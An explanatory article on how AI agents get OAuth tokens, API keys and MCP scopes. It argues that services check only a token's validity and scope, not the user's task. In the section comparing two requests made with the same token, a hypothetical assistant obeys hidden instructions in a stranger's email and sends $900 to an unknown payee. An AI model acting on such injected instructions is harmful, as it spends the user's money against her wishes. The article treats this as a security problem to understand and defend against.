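# Broad, lasting permissions for AI agents, and the limits of checking only that a token is valid

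## What does an AI agent receive when it is connected to a service?

An AI agent is software built around a language model that can take actions, such as reading mail, changing code, querying a database or paying a bill. Most of these actions happen on computers run by others, such as a mail provider or a bank, which will not carry out requests from software they have no reason to trust. The agent therefore needs a credential, a piece of data that it sends with each request as proof of permission. The credential limits what the agent can do to the user's accounts, whether or not the agent works as intended.

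For example, a user might connect an assistant to her mailbox and bank account. A few days later, she types, "Find the email where Bob tells me what I owe him, and pay it." She owes him $100.

The crude way to connect the two accounts would be to give the assistant both passwords. Web applications used to work like this, and *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems. The application had to store the password, typically in clear text. It could reach everything the password opened, and the user couldn't limit what it accessed or for how long. To cut off one application, she had to change the password, which cut off all the others too. A break-in at any of them exposed the whole account.

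OAuth, now the common standard for delegated access, gives the application its own credential. In Hardt's example, a printing service fetches a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site without learning her password. Unlike the printing service, which has one job, an assistant can be given any task the user thinks of.

The 2012 standard kept one option in which the application collects the user's password and exchanges it for a token. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, now forbids this option, partly because it trains people to type their passwords in the wrong places.

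### Connecting the bank, step by step

OAuth has four roles. The user is the "resource owner", and the assistant is the "client". The bank's system that holds the account and carries out transfers is the "resource server", or the service. The authorization server asks the user for consent and issues tokens; the bank can run it together with the service or separately. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, treats an agent that calls outside services as another client application, and OAuth gives it no other role.

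The usual sequence runs as follows.

1. The user clicks "connect my bank" in the assistant. The assistant sends her browser to the bank's authorization server, along with its own identifier, the permissions it wants and an address for the browser to return to.
2. The user logs in on the bank's page, so the assistant never handles her password. The authorization server shows a consent screen, on which the assistant asks to view balances and make transfers, and she allows or refuses.
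3. If she allows it, the authorization server sends the browser back to the assistant with an authorization code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends that it expire within ten minutes.
4. The assistant sends the code directly to the authorization server and gets back an access token, perhaps with a refresh token.
5. The assistant attaches the access token to each request it makes to the service. The service validates the token and, if it is valid, serves the request.

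Sending a code through the browser keeps the access token itself out of the browser, where other software might read it. Current practice also uses PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), which prevents someone who intercepts the code from redeeming it. The assistant generates a random secret at the start, sends only a hash of it in step 1, and must send the secret itself in step 4.

The user takes part only in the first three steps. The assistant repeats the last one without her for every later task, as long as its tokens work. Connecting the mailbox requires going through the same steps again, with a separate consent screen, so the assistant then holds two sets of tokens from two providers that may have no information about each other. An agent that works for no particular user, such as a nightly reporting job, can skip the consent screen and obtain a token with its own credentials.

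This sequence involves both authentication, which establishes who is calling, and authorization, which determines what the caller may do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines the first as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request and the second as granting access. The bank authenticates the user when she logs in, and it authenticates the assistant in step 4 if the assistant has registered credentials to show. The user authorizes the assistant when she presses "allow". After that, a valid token stands in for both, as good evidence that somebody logged in and agreed to something at some point.

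### Tokens, scopes and keys

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a companion standard on using tokens in web requests, gives a sample of what comes back in step 4. The sample contains an access token, which is a meaningless-looking string of characters; the token's type, "Bearer"; its lifetime, 3,600 seconds; and a refresh token.

"Bearer" means that anyone who holds the token can use it as any other holder could, without needing a cryptographic key to prove who they are. A cloakroom ticket works the same way. The token may be a reference that the service looks up, or it may contain the digitally signed permission details. The assistant usually cannot read the token and does not need to.

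The permissions take the form of scopes, short labels such as "read mail" or "make transfers". Each authorization server defines its own, and there is no central registry, so "read mail" at one provider may cover attachments and old archives while the nearest equivalent elsewhere does not. Programs use the labels, and the consent screen shows the user the provider's description of them. The authorization server can also grant less than the assistant asked for, but it must then report the scope it granted.

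When the assistant pays Bob, its request to the bank looks roughly like this:

```
POST /transfers
Authorization: Bearer q7Rk29LmXe

{"to": "Bob", "amount": 100}
```

The second line contains the token. The last line gives the details that turn the general function "transfer" into an operation, meaning one concrete call. The user's grant covers the function, but neither Bob nor the $100 appeared on the consent screen or in the token's scope. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same example and points out that the bank can only ask the user to choose between letting the agent make transfers and abandoning the task.

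The authorization server may issue a refresh token so that the user doesn't have to log in again every hour, when the access token expires. The assistant sends the refresh token to the authorization server, never to the service, and receives a new access token with the same scope or a narrower one. The assistant's access to the bank can therefore last much longer than an hour.

Many agents connect without OAuth. An API key is a fixed string that a developer copies from a service's settings into the agent's configuration. South describes such keys as "static, shared secrets". A personal access token is a similar string that a user generates from her own account to use in place of her password, and many services let her choose its permissions. Like a bearer token, both usually work for anyone who holds them. They differ from OAuth tokens mainly in how much access they give and how long they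 last.

| Credential | How the agent gets it | Typical reach | Typical lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access token | The user consents and the authorization server issues it | The granted scopes, often at one service | An hour or less, if the issuer follows Jones and Hardt |
| Refresh token | It comes with the access token | New access tokens within the same grant | Longer than the access token, at the issuer's discretion |
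| API key | A developer copies it from the service's settings | Whatever the service ties to the key, often a whole account or project | Until somebody deletes or replaces it |
| Personal access token | The user generates it in her account | Her own access, or the part of it she selects | Until a date she picks; some services allow no end date |

### What MCP adds, and what it leaves to OAuth

OAuth covers permission, but not how an assistant learns that a bank offers transfers or how to phrase a request for one. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for that. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits had passed 400 million by July 2026, four times the level at the start of the year, and the directory for Anthropic's assistant listed over 950 MCP servers.

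An MCP server sits in front of a mailbox, a bank or a database and offers "tools", which are named functions with descriptions of their inputs. The language model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the software around the model sends the call, which specifies the operation in a standard, readable form. In the sample call that Model Context Protocol (2026) published with the release candidate for its July revision, the tool is "search" and the input is "otters". For a bank, the tool would be "transfer" and the inputs would be Bob and $100.

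MCP adds much less on permission. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. When an MCP server on the web uses it, the server takes the OAuth role of the service and the assistant's MCP software takes the role of the client. The steps are the ones above, with some preliminaries. The assistant's first request has no token, so the server refuses it and directs the assistant to the right authorization server. When the assistant then asks for a token, it must name the MCP server the token is for. Every later request must include the token.

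If a later request needs a scope that the token lacks, the server can refuse the request and name the missing scope. The assistant can then ask the authorization server for a token with broader scope. MCP's maintainers call this step-up authorization. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) argues that MCP applies established OAuth practice rather than a new architecture, and the rules support that claim.

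In a company, the user may not even see a consent screen. Anthropic offers a setup in which an administrator approves a connection once for the whole organization, and employees inherit it when they first log in.

MCP's authorization rules also leave two cases uncovered. The first is a local MCP server, which runs on the user's own machine and normally takes its credentials from that machine's environment. In practice, that often means an API key or a personal access token in a settings file. The second is the connection between an MCP server and the service it accesses. If a third party runs the server that connects the assistant to the mailbox, that server needs its own credential for the mailbox, and South notes that this connection often depends on custom arrangements. The assistant could connect to the server with a token that expires in an hour while the server holds a permanent key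 to the mailbox, and the user might never see the difference.

### Least privilege, the confused deputy and prompt injection

The oldest relevant rule is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", chiefly to limit the damage from accidents and errors. For OAuth, Lodderstedt and colleagues advise restricting each access token to the minimum that "the particular application or use case" requires. That minimum depends on how the job is defined. Paying Bob requires permission for only one transfer of $100, while an assistant that helps with mail and money in general needs the power to make transfers.

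A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate authority for the wrong party or purpose because someone led it to. Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a nearly true story about a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory to keep usage statistics. A user told it to write debugging output to a file that happened to be the company's billing record, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite it. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, itself and the user, and no way to specify which one it was using.

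In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in content an AI agent will read, such as a web page, a document or the output of a tool, and the agent follows them as though its user had given them. Sharma and colleagues note that such instructions can steer actions the agent takes with the user's credentials. The assistant in the example is an obvious target because anyone who knows the user's email address can send her text that the assistant will read, and the assistant can also move her money.

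### The default

In the usual arrangement, the user approves a wide set of scopes at setup, because nobody can list her future tasks in advance. The assistant reuses that integration-time grant for everything she later asks of it. On each call, the service runs a token-validity check, which tests whether the token is genuine, meant for this service, unexpired and sufficient in scope. The transfer of $100 to Bob passes this check, and so does a transfer of $900 to a stranger, which goes through unless a spending limit or fraud filter catches it.

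## Why are agents given wide permissions at setup?

The user's first task required a single $100 payment, but the assistant got permission to make any transfer. This could happen even if everyone was careful, because the bank offered no narrower permission.

### A scope names a function

A scope covers a whole function, such as making payments, rather than a single operation. It can't include the amount, the payee, or the fact that the user wanted only one payment.

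Finer scopes, such as "transfer up to $500", would narrow an agent's permissions, but they multiply quickly. A customer with three accounts, 40 payees and ten amount ranges would need 1,200 scopes to cover transfers alone. Each would still be too wide, since a scope for transfers of up to $500 to Bob lets the assistant pay him $499 when the customer owes him $100.

A harder problem is that the right value often isn't known yet when the user consents, so even a very long list of scopes couldn't include it. Sharma and colleagues give the example of transferring a quarter of a Citi balance to Chase, where the amount depends on a figure the agent has to look up at another bank. In the task about Bob, the assistant likewise learns the amount only when it opens his email.

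An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets an application include details such as an amount and a payee in its permission request. The bank could then ask the user to approve a payment of $100 to Bob and nothing else. Sharma and colleagues object that every call would need its own approval, so the user would be back to confirming each step. This objection is weaker for payments, which are fairly rare and which people expect to approve, than for a task made up of dozens of small calls.

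The PAuth paper simulated calls that used the right function but changed the amount or the recipient, and every one passed a scope check. This follows from the definition of a scope, so the test is more an illustration of the problem than a discovery. Under the paper's proposal, the service would compare each call with the user's task.

### Nobody can list the future tasks

Even if scopes described functions perfectly, someone would still have to choose among them at setup, before the user has given the agent a task.

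Automation services faced this problem years before AI agents did. IFTTT, short for "If This Then That", lets people write rules such as "if there is a smoke alarm, turn off my oven". Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues (2018), in *Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms*, studied how it obtained its OAuth tokens. A user connected each service once, through what IFTTT called a channel, and could then write any number of rules. To avoid asking for consent with every new rule, IFTTT asked once per channel, so it had to request enough permission for everything the channel could do, and possibly for functions it might add later. A user whose only rule added a row to a spreadsheet also granted the permissions needed to upload files and create documents.

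IFTTT's developers could list every trigger and action it offered and work out which permissions those required. An assistant that accepts ordinary sentences has no such list. Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse*, a report on AI agents in companies, observes that such an agent's purpose changes with every prompt, so its developer has to guess which permissions it will need. If a scope is missing, a task fails in front of the user and the developer has to fix it. An unnecessary scope causes no visible problem unless the agent makes a mistake or somebody steals the token, and then the user bears most of the loss.

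Commercial plans also encourage wide permissions. According to Material Security's *Taming OAuth Sprawl*, developers often request the maximum permissions at the start so that they can add features later. Material Security sells software for managing these grants and offers this as an observation rather than a measurement, but the incentive is plausible.

### Services offer coarse scopes, and narrow ones break things

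Sometimes a developer knows exactly what access the software needs but can't request only that. Material Security gives the example of an app that scans a mailbox for receipts but can't request access to only the messages labeled "receipt". Gmail has a read-only scope, which would at least prevent the app from sending mail, but no scope that limits access to messages with a particular label.

Fernandes and colleagues found worse cases among the devices people connected to IFTTT. MyFox, a home security system, had no scopes. Its IFTTT channel was meant for arming and disarming the alarm, but the channel's token could also stop the cameras recording and turn on the heating. Particle, a maker of small programmable chips, gave IFTTT a scope called "ifttt". The researchers used a token with that scope to replace the software on a chip, which no IFTTT rule could do.

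The Google Drive case is the most instructive for agents. IFTTT deliberately left file deletion out of its menu because it considered deletion too risky, but a token with the scopes it requested could still delete files. Similarly, when a developer hides a dangerous tool from an AI agent, the token used by the remaining tools keeps all its permissions.

Even where narrow scopes exist, client software may handle them badly. In February 2026, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, posted a bug report titled *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*. When a tool needed a scope the user had not yet granted, the editor offered no way to add it, so the user had to log out completely and go through consent again. This is a single report about one version of one product, but it shows why a user might grant every permission the next time to avoid repeating the process.

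API keys are appealing partly because they avoid these troubles. In the Help Net Security interview *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, Token Security's chief executive Itamar Apelblat blames "convenience, speed, and fragmented ownership" for the continued use of fixed keys. Pasting in a key is the fastest way to get a demonstration working. Many people now building chatbots are business users, and Apelblat says most of them know about passwords and API keys but don't understand OAuth. A key may also come with no choice of permissions, like the account-wide token that the hosting company Railway issues.

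### How MCP's rules choose scopes

The 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends that clients request only the scopes they need, but whether they can do so depends largely on the server. MCP recommends that the server name the required scopes when it refuses a client's first request, which carries no token. The client then requests those scopes. If the refusal names none, the client should request every scope on the server's published `scopes_supported` list. If there is no list either, the client leaves scopes out of its request, and the authorization server decides which to grant.

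An assistant that gets no guidance on which scopes to request asks for every scope the server lists. This is harmless if the list is short, and the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) intend it to contain only the minimum for basic functions, with other scopes requested as needed. But the field's name suggests a complete list to anyone who hasn't read the explanation. MCP's *Security Best Practices* lists publishing all possible scopes in this field as a common mistake. It describes how an attacker could then obtain a token that opens all of a company's files, databases and administrative functions, because the server listed every scope and the client requested them all.

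The maintainers' reason for the rule is that a general-purpose client typically has too little information about a particular service to choose among its scopes. An assistant connecting to an accounting system for the first time cannot tell whether it will need a scope called "ledger:reconcile". Requesting the full list lets the authorization server and the user decide on suitable permissions at the consent screen.

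This works only if the consent screen offers a choice, and OAuth leaves the screen's design to each provider. *Decoupled-IFTTT* (Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper from the same project, examined the consent process at 128 services that worked with IFTTT. At 122 of them, users could only accept all the requested scopes or none. This lack of choice was a bigger problem than poor explanation, since 101 of the 128 services described the scopes well or acceptably. The data are about ten years old and some providers will have improved since, but the MCP rule depends on a choice that OAuth does not require providers to offer.

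#### How the set of scopes grows

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses step-up authorization to avoid asking for too many permissions at the start. Suppose a user connects her assistant to an MCP server for her file storage and approves each request as it comes. The first two scope labels below come from MCP's published sample messages, and the third is invented.

| Her task | Scope the server names | Scopes the assistant requests | What the new token allows |
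|---|---|---|---|
| "Find my lease" | `files:read` | `files:read` | Reading |
| "Save a note of the end date" | `files:write` | `files:read`, `files:write` | Reading and writing |
| "Share the folder with my accountant" | `files:share` | `files:read`, `files:write`, `files:share` | Reading, writing and sharing |

The next morning she asks when the lease ends. The assistant only needs to read one file to answer, but the token it now sends would also let it overwrite her files or share them with a stranger. Every request was reasonable, and the server named the narrowest scope each time. The set of scopes grew because the rules call for the client to request its earlier scopes along with the new ones. The step-up procedure has no step for giving a scope back when a task ends.

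A server can also make an agent's permissions grow faster. *Security Best Practices* lets a server that refuses a request choose which scopes to ask for: only those the operation needs, those plus related scopes that clients commonly use together, or those plus whatever it expects the client to need soon. A server that asked for scopes it expected the client to need could have named `files:share` at the second task, before the user had thought of sharing anything. The page recommends adding the related scopes, so that the user has to authorize requests less often.

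There is a practical reason for keeping the earlier scopes. Ahmet Soormally, in *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, describes what happened when his company, WunderGraph, built an MCP server with a separate scope for each tool and tested it with MCP's official TypeScript software:

1. The agent had a token for `employees:read` and successfully listed the employees. It then tried to update a record, and the server refused, naming `employees:write`.
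2. The client software asked for `employees:write` alone. The new token allowed writing but no longer allowed reading.
3. The next request that involved reading failed. The client asked for `employees:read` alone and lost the permission to write.
4. The browser opened for another authorization, and then another, without end.

Soormally proposed that servers name only the scopes the current operation requires and that clients keep track of the scopes they have accumulated. The July 2026 rules take the same position, which Tabata presents as support for long-running work. This fixes the loop but also makes accumulating scopes the recommended behaviour, though a developer could have escaped the loop just as easily by requesting both scopes at the start.

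Step-up is still better than asking for everything at setup. A user who only reads her files never grants permission to change them, and each scope she grants corresponds to something she once asked for, unless the server has named extra ones. But the benefit shrinks with use. After a year of varied requests, the assistant's token may be about as broad as the one a careless developer would have requested at setup.

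When a server skips MCP's optional authorization, or runs locally with a key from the user's machine, it doesn't publish a list of scopes, name the missing scope when it refuses a request, or support step-up authorization. From its first call, the assistant has whatever access somebody selected when generating the key.

### The case for wide grants

Narrow permissions mean more questions for the user. Sharma and colleagues built a test set of 100 tasks for agents, of which 44 required at least three tool calls and 26 required at least five. If every task needs at least one call, a user who confirmed each call would have to do so at least 240 times. Many of these confirmations would concern intermediate values that the user never specified and could not easily check.

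Sharma and colleagues argue that users can't practically verify a stream of low-level calls, so they switch on automatic approval. Token Security describes the same approval fatigue among employees who run agents on their own computers. Neither gives a figure for how often this happens. If they are right, frequent prompts offer little protection, and one consent screen that a user reads properly may protect her more than hundreds that she clicks through.

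To limit interruptions, MCP's maintainers recommend that a server name all the scopes an operation needs at once. Naming missing scopes one at a time makes the user go through several rounds of approval for a single operation. But *Security Best Practices* warns that long lists can lead to "consent abandonment", in which users turn down a dialog because it lists too many scopes. A developer who wants people to finish connecting the product therefore has some reason to keep the list short.

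Unattended work is a stronger reason to grant wide permissions at setup. Many agents run on a schedule or start when an email or support ticket arrives, with nobody there to approve requests. If an agent discovers overnight that it lacks a scope, the work waits until somebody wakes up. The MCP rules allow a client acting on its own behalf to abandon a request immediately if it lacks the needed scope. Tabata points out that agents may keep running long after the user's last interaction and may need more privileges as they learn more. He recommends refresh tokens and incremental authorization for this. Refresh tokens keep the agent running while the user is away, but an incremental request that needs the user's consent still has to wait.

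Much unattended work is predictable. A nightly reporting job reads the same tables each time, so its developer can list the permissions it needs more confidently than anyone could for a personal assistant. Wide permissions are hardest to avoid when an agent handles varied tasks while its user is away, which is also when a mistake would go unnoticed for longest.

Agents are also given wide permissions to make them more useful. Token Security, whose business is restricting agents' access, concedes that an agent's usefulness rises with its access. For example, an assistant that can read mail but not send it can't reply on the user's behalf.

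An automation platform can, however, combine narrow permissions with few prompts. Fernandes and colleagues built a version of one that did so in their 2018 paper. The user still approved each service once, but a small program on her phone kept the resulting broad credential. When she created a rule by clicking on a trigger and an action, the program used that credential to obtain a token valid for one function with specific details, such as setting a thermostat to 68 degrees. Only this token went to the platform. She saw no extra prompts, and the checks added less than 15 milliseconds to each rule and reduced throughput by 2.5%.

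The design required online services to issue a new kind of token. It also relied on users choosing from a menu, where a click on "turn off oven" identifies exactly one function. For a request like "Pay Bob what I owe him", software would have to translate the sentence into functions and details before anyone could issue a token.

### How common are wide grants?

Showing that a grant is too wide requires comparing what the credential permits with what the software needs. Fernandes and colleagues made this comparison for IFTTT in a 2017 paper. IFTTT had 297 channels in April 2016, and the researchers could measure 69 of them from outside. They studied 24 of these in depth, including 16 that controlled physical devices, and obtained tokens with the same privileges as IFTTT's own. They then tested all 941 functions that the services behind these channels offered to outside software, to see which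 ones worked even though the channel did not need them.

Fernandes and colleagues found such surplus functions in 18 of the 24 channels, or 75%, including ten of the 16 for physical devices. The sample was small and not random, but the 24 channels covered about 80% of the rules that involved the 69. The result also understates unused permissions, because it counts only functions beyond the channel's whole menu. A user with a single rule had granted further permissions that she wasn't using.

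None of the recent figures on AI agents is based on a comparison like this one. They measure things that tend to accompany excess permission, such as sensitive scopes, abandoned grants and fixed keys. Most come from companies that sell products to address the problem.

#### Grants inside companies

Material Security's *The Access You Forgot You Granted* (2026) has the most detailed counts. The company analysed 22,332 applications that employees at 21 of its customers had connected to Google Workspace. Of these, 5,461 (24.5%) had at least one scope that Google classifies as restricted, such as full access to Gmail or Drive. Of 356 publicly available AI and automation applications, 181 had at least one scope that was either restricted or in the milder "sensitive" class.

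That is 51% of the AI applications, compared with 53.4% of all the public applications that Material Security could verify. By this measure, AI tools ask for about as much access as other software does. A sensitive scope also doesn't prove that a grant is too wide, and Material Security acknowledges that many of these applications are legitimate business tools that can't work without such access. Agents differ in how they use it. An agent with permission to send mail decides for itself when to send a message, while an ordinary mail add-on with the same scope sends one when its code calls for it.

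Disuse is better evidence of excess, since an application that nobody uses needs no access. Material Security recorded no activity in the previous 90 days for 47.2% of the applications, though their grants still worked. It also found 1,064 applications that had once been used but had no current users, and the two groups may overlap. *The OAuth & Google Workspace Risk Report*, the web page that presents Material Security's full study, puts the unused share at 51.5% and gives 24.5% as a share of grants instead of applications. These differences make the exact percentages hard to trust, but on either figure about half of the connections were idle. The median company had 1,760 grants, too many for one administrator to review carefully by hand.

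For AI agents, the most quoted figure is Token Security's finding that 65.4% of "agentic chatbots" had never been used since they were created, yet still had active access. An agentic chatbot here is a chat assistant, such as a custom GPT, that somebody has connected to company systems or data. The company also found that 51% of the external actions set up for these chatbots used hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth, and 41% of the chatbots with access to external tools could both read and write.

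These numbers come from the environments of Token Security's customers, and the company does not say how many customers or chatbots it counted. Its customers may differ from other firms, at least in being worried enough to buy the product. The 65.4% probably includes many experiments that an employee built in ten minutes and then forgot, but a forgotten chatbot's key works as well as any other. The 51% is a share of actions, not chatbots, so a few chatbots with many actions could have a large effect on it. Some of the 41% surely needed write access to do their jobs, such as filing expense claims.

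#### Surveys of security staff

*Automating OAuth Grant Management* (Kate Hutchinson, 2026) reports a Material Security survey of 45 security leaders on the monitoring of such grants. 45% (about 20 people) said they were neglecting the governance of OAuth applications, and 33% (about 15 people) relied on manual processes. Nothing indicates that the sample was random, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way on the first figure.

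A later article that Material Security contributed to The Hacker News, a security news site, repeats the survey's percentages but omits its sample size. It says that 80% of security leaders consider unmanaged OAuth grants a critical or significant risk. In Hutchinson's account, the 80% rated automating the management of grants as a significant or critical priority. The two statements are related, but a security manager could easily agree with one and not the other.

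A larger survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found that 82% of enterprises had AI agents in their environments that they had not known about. The survey collected 418 responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security paid for it and helped write the questions, while the association's analysts handled the data. The finding is about unknown agents, not wide permissions, but enterprises can't narrow the permissions of agents they don't know about.

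#### MCP servers on the open internet

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), academic researchers with no product to sell, measured MCP servers in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They used two search engines for internet-connected machines to find 28,715 possible servers, sent each one MCP's opening message, and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one false positive.

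| How the server controlled access | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

About 70% of the servers therefore didn't use OAuth, and MCP's rules on choosing scopes didn't apply to them. A server with no authentication lets anyone who finds it use all the tools it exposes. But most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One, however, was a company's internal customer database, which the owner had exposed by mistake. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

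The researchers also tested 119 of the OAuth servers in depth and found at least one security flaw in every one. Most had flaws in how they let new client software register itself, which could help an attacker obtain a token but would not expand the token's permissions. The 119 don't represent all 2,428, because they were limited to servers that allowed automatic registration and that the team could test from start to finish. More relevant here, 81 of the 119 also connected to another service on the user's behalf. For these servers, the scopes the user grants to her assistant are only part of the access involved, because the server obtains a second permission from the service behind it.

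*Exposed by Design* (2026), another assessment of MCP servers on the internet, reports a higher figure. Its researchers audited 414 servers by interacting with them and found that 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth. The gap between 70% and 92% may come from how each team selected its servers, since a server that requires no login is easier to audit. In a wider pool of 640 servers, the same researchers counted 687 tools for running operating-system commands without a credential.

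Both studies count servers rather than traffic, so a student's abandoned demo counts as much as a bank's main connection. They also miss servers inside company networks and on users' own machines, where the API keys in settings files are stored.

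## What does a service check when an agent calls it, and why not the task?

The permission a user grants at setup takes effect only when a service accepts it. Each time the assistant sends a request, the bank decides whether to carry it out using the request and the token. It doesn't have the email in which Bob named the amount, or the user's instruction to pay him.

### What the token contains

The 2012 OAuth standard set no format for tokens, and vendors invented their own. Bertocci's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* defined a common format, which became a standard in 2021. According to Duende Software's *Why a Standard JWT Access Token Matters* (2026), every major identity provider now supports it. A JSON Web Token, or JWT, is a short piece of structured text with a digital signature. If the user's bank follows the standard, the assistant's token might contain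 the following.

| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `typ` | at+jwt | This is an access token in the standard format |
| `alg`, `kid` | RS256, key-7 | The signature method and the signing key |
| `iss` | login.bank.example | The authorization server that issued the token |
| `sub` | customer-48213 | The user who consented |
| `aud` | api.bank.example | The service the token is for (its "audience") |
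| `client_id` | assistant-app | The software that obtained the token |
| `scope` | balances:read transfers:write | The permissions granted |
| `iat` | 1796205600 | Time of issue in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:00 on 2 December 2026 |
| `exp` | 1796209200 | Time of expiry, one hour later |
| `jti` | 9f31c2 | An identifier for this one token |

An issuer can add more to the token, such as the user's roles in a company, or when and how she logged in. The login time and method stay the same in every token the client later obtains by refreshing, so a token issued in December can contain the date of a login in March.

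### The check, step by step

Bertocci lists the tests that a service must run on such a token. With the scope test added, the bank's procedure looks like this:

1. **Type.** The bank confirms that `typ` has the required value. Otherwise somebody could pass off an ID token, a similar signed record that applications receive when a user logs in, as an access token.
2. **Signature.** The authorization server signs each token with a private key and publishes the matching public key. The bank uses the public key to verify the signature. If anyone has altered the token, for example to add a scope or postpone the expiry, this test fails. The bank must also reject tokens whose `alg` field is "none", meaning unsigned.
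3. **Issuer.** The `iss` value must exactly match the authorization server that the bank trusts.
4. **Audience.** The `aud` value must include the bank's own identifier. Without this test, a dishonest service that received a token from the assistant could try it at the bank.
5. **Expiry.** The current time must be earlier than `exp`. Bertocci allows a few minutes' leeway because clocks differ.
6. **Scope.** The bank looks up which scope the requested function needs and confirms that the token includes it.

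If any of the first five tests fails, the bank returns the error "invalid_token", and the assistant can try to get a new token. If the token lacks a required scope, the bank returns "insufficient_scope", the error that starts step-up authorization in MCP.

In pseudocode, the whole check is short:

```
handle(request):
    token = decode(request.authorization)
    key   = published_keys[token.kid]

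    if token.typ != "at+jwt":               refuse "invalid_token"
    if not signature_ok(token, key):        refuse "invalid_token"
    if token.iss != "login.bank.example":   refuse "invalid_token"
    if "api.bank.example" not in token.aud: refuse "invalid_token"
    if now() >= token.exp:                  refuse "invalid_token"

    needed = required_scope[request.function]
    if needed not in token.scope:           refuse "insufficient_scope"

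    carry_out(request.function, request.details)
```

Bob's name and the $100 are in `request.details`, which first appears on the last line, after the bank has made its decision.

Lodderstedt and colleagues call for a stricter check, in which a service must verify on every request that the token was meant for "that particular action on the particular resource". A bank could do this with tokens that specify a payee and an amount. But if the token contains only a scope such as `transfers:write`, the bank can verify only that the action is a transfer.

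The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires the same check of servers that use its authorization rules. Each server must validate every token as OAuth prescribes and confirm that the token was issued for that server. It must not accept tokens meant for another recipient or pass them on.

### Looking the token up instead

The steps above suit tokens that contain their own details. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2026), a draft of the next version of OAuth, calls these tokens self-encoded and contrasts them with reference tokens. A reference token is only a string, so the service has to look up what it stands for. If the bank runs its service and its authorization server as one system, the two can share a database. Otherwise, the service can ask the authorization server, using a procedure that *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardized.

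To introspect a token, the bank's service sends it to the authorization server, along with the service's own credential so that outsiders cannot use introspection to guess valid tokens. The authorization server then checks, where applicable, whether the token has expired or been revoked, whether its signature is valid and whether this service may accept it. If the token passes, the reply contains `"active": true` and usually the scope, user, client and expiry time. Otherwise, the reply is only `"active": false`, with no reason given. The service itself must still check whether the scope covers the requested function.

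Verifying tokens locally is faster. It saves one network request for every access, according to Authlib's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, the documentation of a programming library. But a service that only verifies tokens locally will normally accept a revoked token until the token expires. Services that use introspection often accept some delay in detecting revocation too. Richer allows them to store and reuse a reply, which reduces traffic but means that a revoked token can keep working until the stored reply expires. He suggests that highly sensitive systems turn this storage off.

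Introspection could be extended to cover the purpose of a request. Richer allows a service to send extra context with its query, such as the caller's network address, and allows the authorization server to add fields to its reply. A bank could therefore ask whether a particular payment was part of what the user wanted. But its authorization server would have no information about this, because its last contact with the user was at the consent screen, before she had given the assistant any task.

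With an API key, the service usually has less to check. It looks up the key, finds the account and any permissions tied to it, and goes ahead with the request.

### Two requests with the same token

Suppose the assistant holds the token shown above. At 10:20 it finds Bob's email and pays him $100. During the search it opens a stranger's message with hidden instructions to send $900 to R. Vale, and at 10:21 it follows them.

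| Test | What the bank compares | $100 to Bob | $900 to R. Vale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | `typ` with the required value | Pass | Pass |
| Signature | The token with the issuer's public key | Pass | Pass |
| Issuer | `iss` with the trusted issuer | Pass | Pass |
| Audience | `aud` with the bank's own identifier | Pass | Pass |
| Expiry | The clock with 11:00 | Pass | Pass |
| Scope | "transfer" with the granted scopes | Pass | Pass |

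The tests had to give the same results for both requests because they use the token, the function name, the clock and some facts about the bank, and only the clock had changed. Stronger cryptography would make no difference, and neither would introspection, because the bank would send the same string and get the same reply. Sharma and colleagues write that, for the server, each action taken with a token is "indistinguishable from every other action the scope permits".

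The check does stop other misuse. If the hidden text had told the assistant to close the account, the bank would have refused, assuming closing an account needs a scope the token lacks. It would also have refused a forged token or one issued for the mail provider.

Checking the payee and the amount would not fully solve the problem either. Suppose the user really owed R. Vale a $900 deposit on a flat and had asked the assistant to pay it. The assistant would have sent the same request, and the bank should have carried it out. The two cases differ only in what the user asked for, and the request doesn't include that.

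*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 sources on how to identify AI agents, reaches the same conclusion about newer, more elaborate credentials: certificates that identify a running program, tokens tied to a secret key, and hardware that proves which code is running. An agent taken over through prompt injection still runs the same code with the same keys, so it passes every test of its identity.

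### Why the task is missing

Ordinary tokens have no field for a purpose. Bertocci's required fields cover who issued the token, for whom, for which service and for how long. Richer's standard reply has twelve fields, and none of them describes a task. Both standards allow extra fields, so an issuer could add one called "purpose", but it would have no reliable way to fill it in. The authorization server issues the first token when the user connects the assistant, and a refresh normally happens without her. The server has no information at either point about what she is about to ask for.

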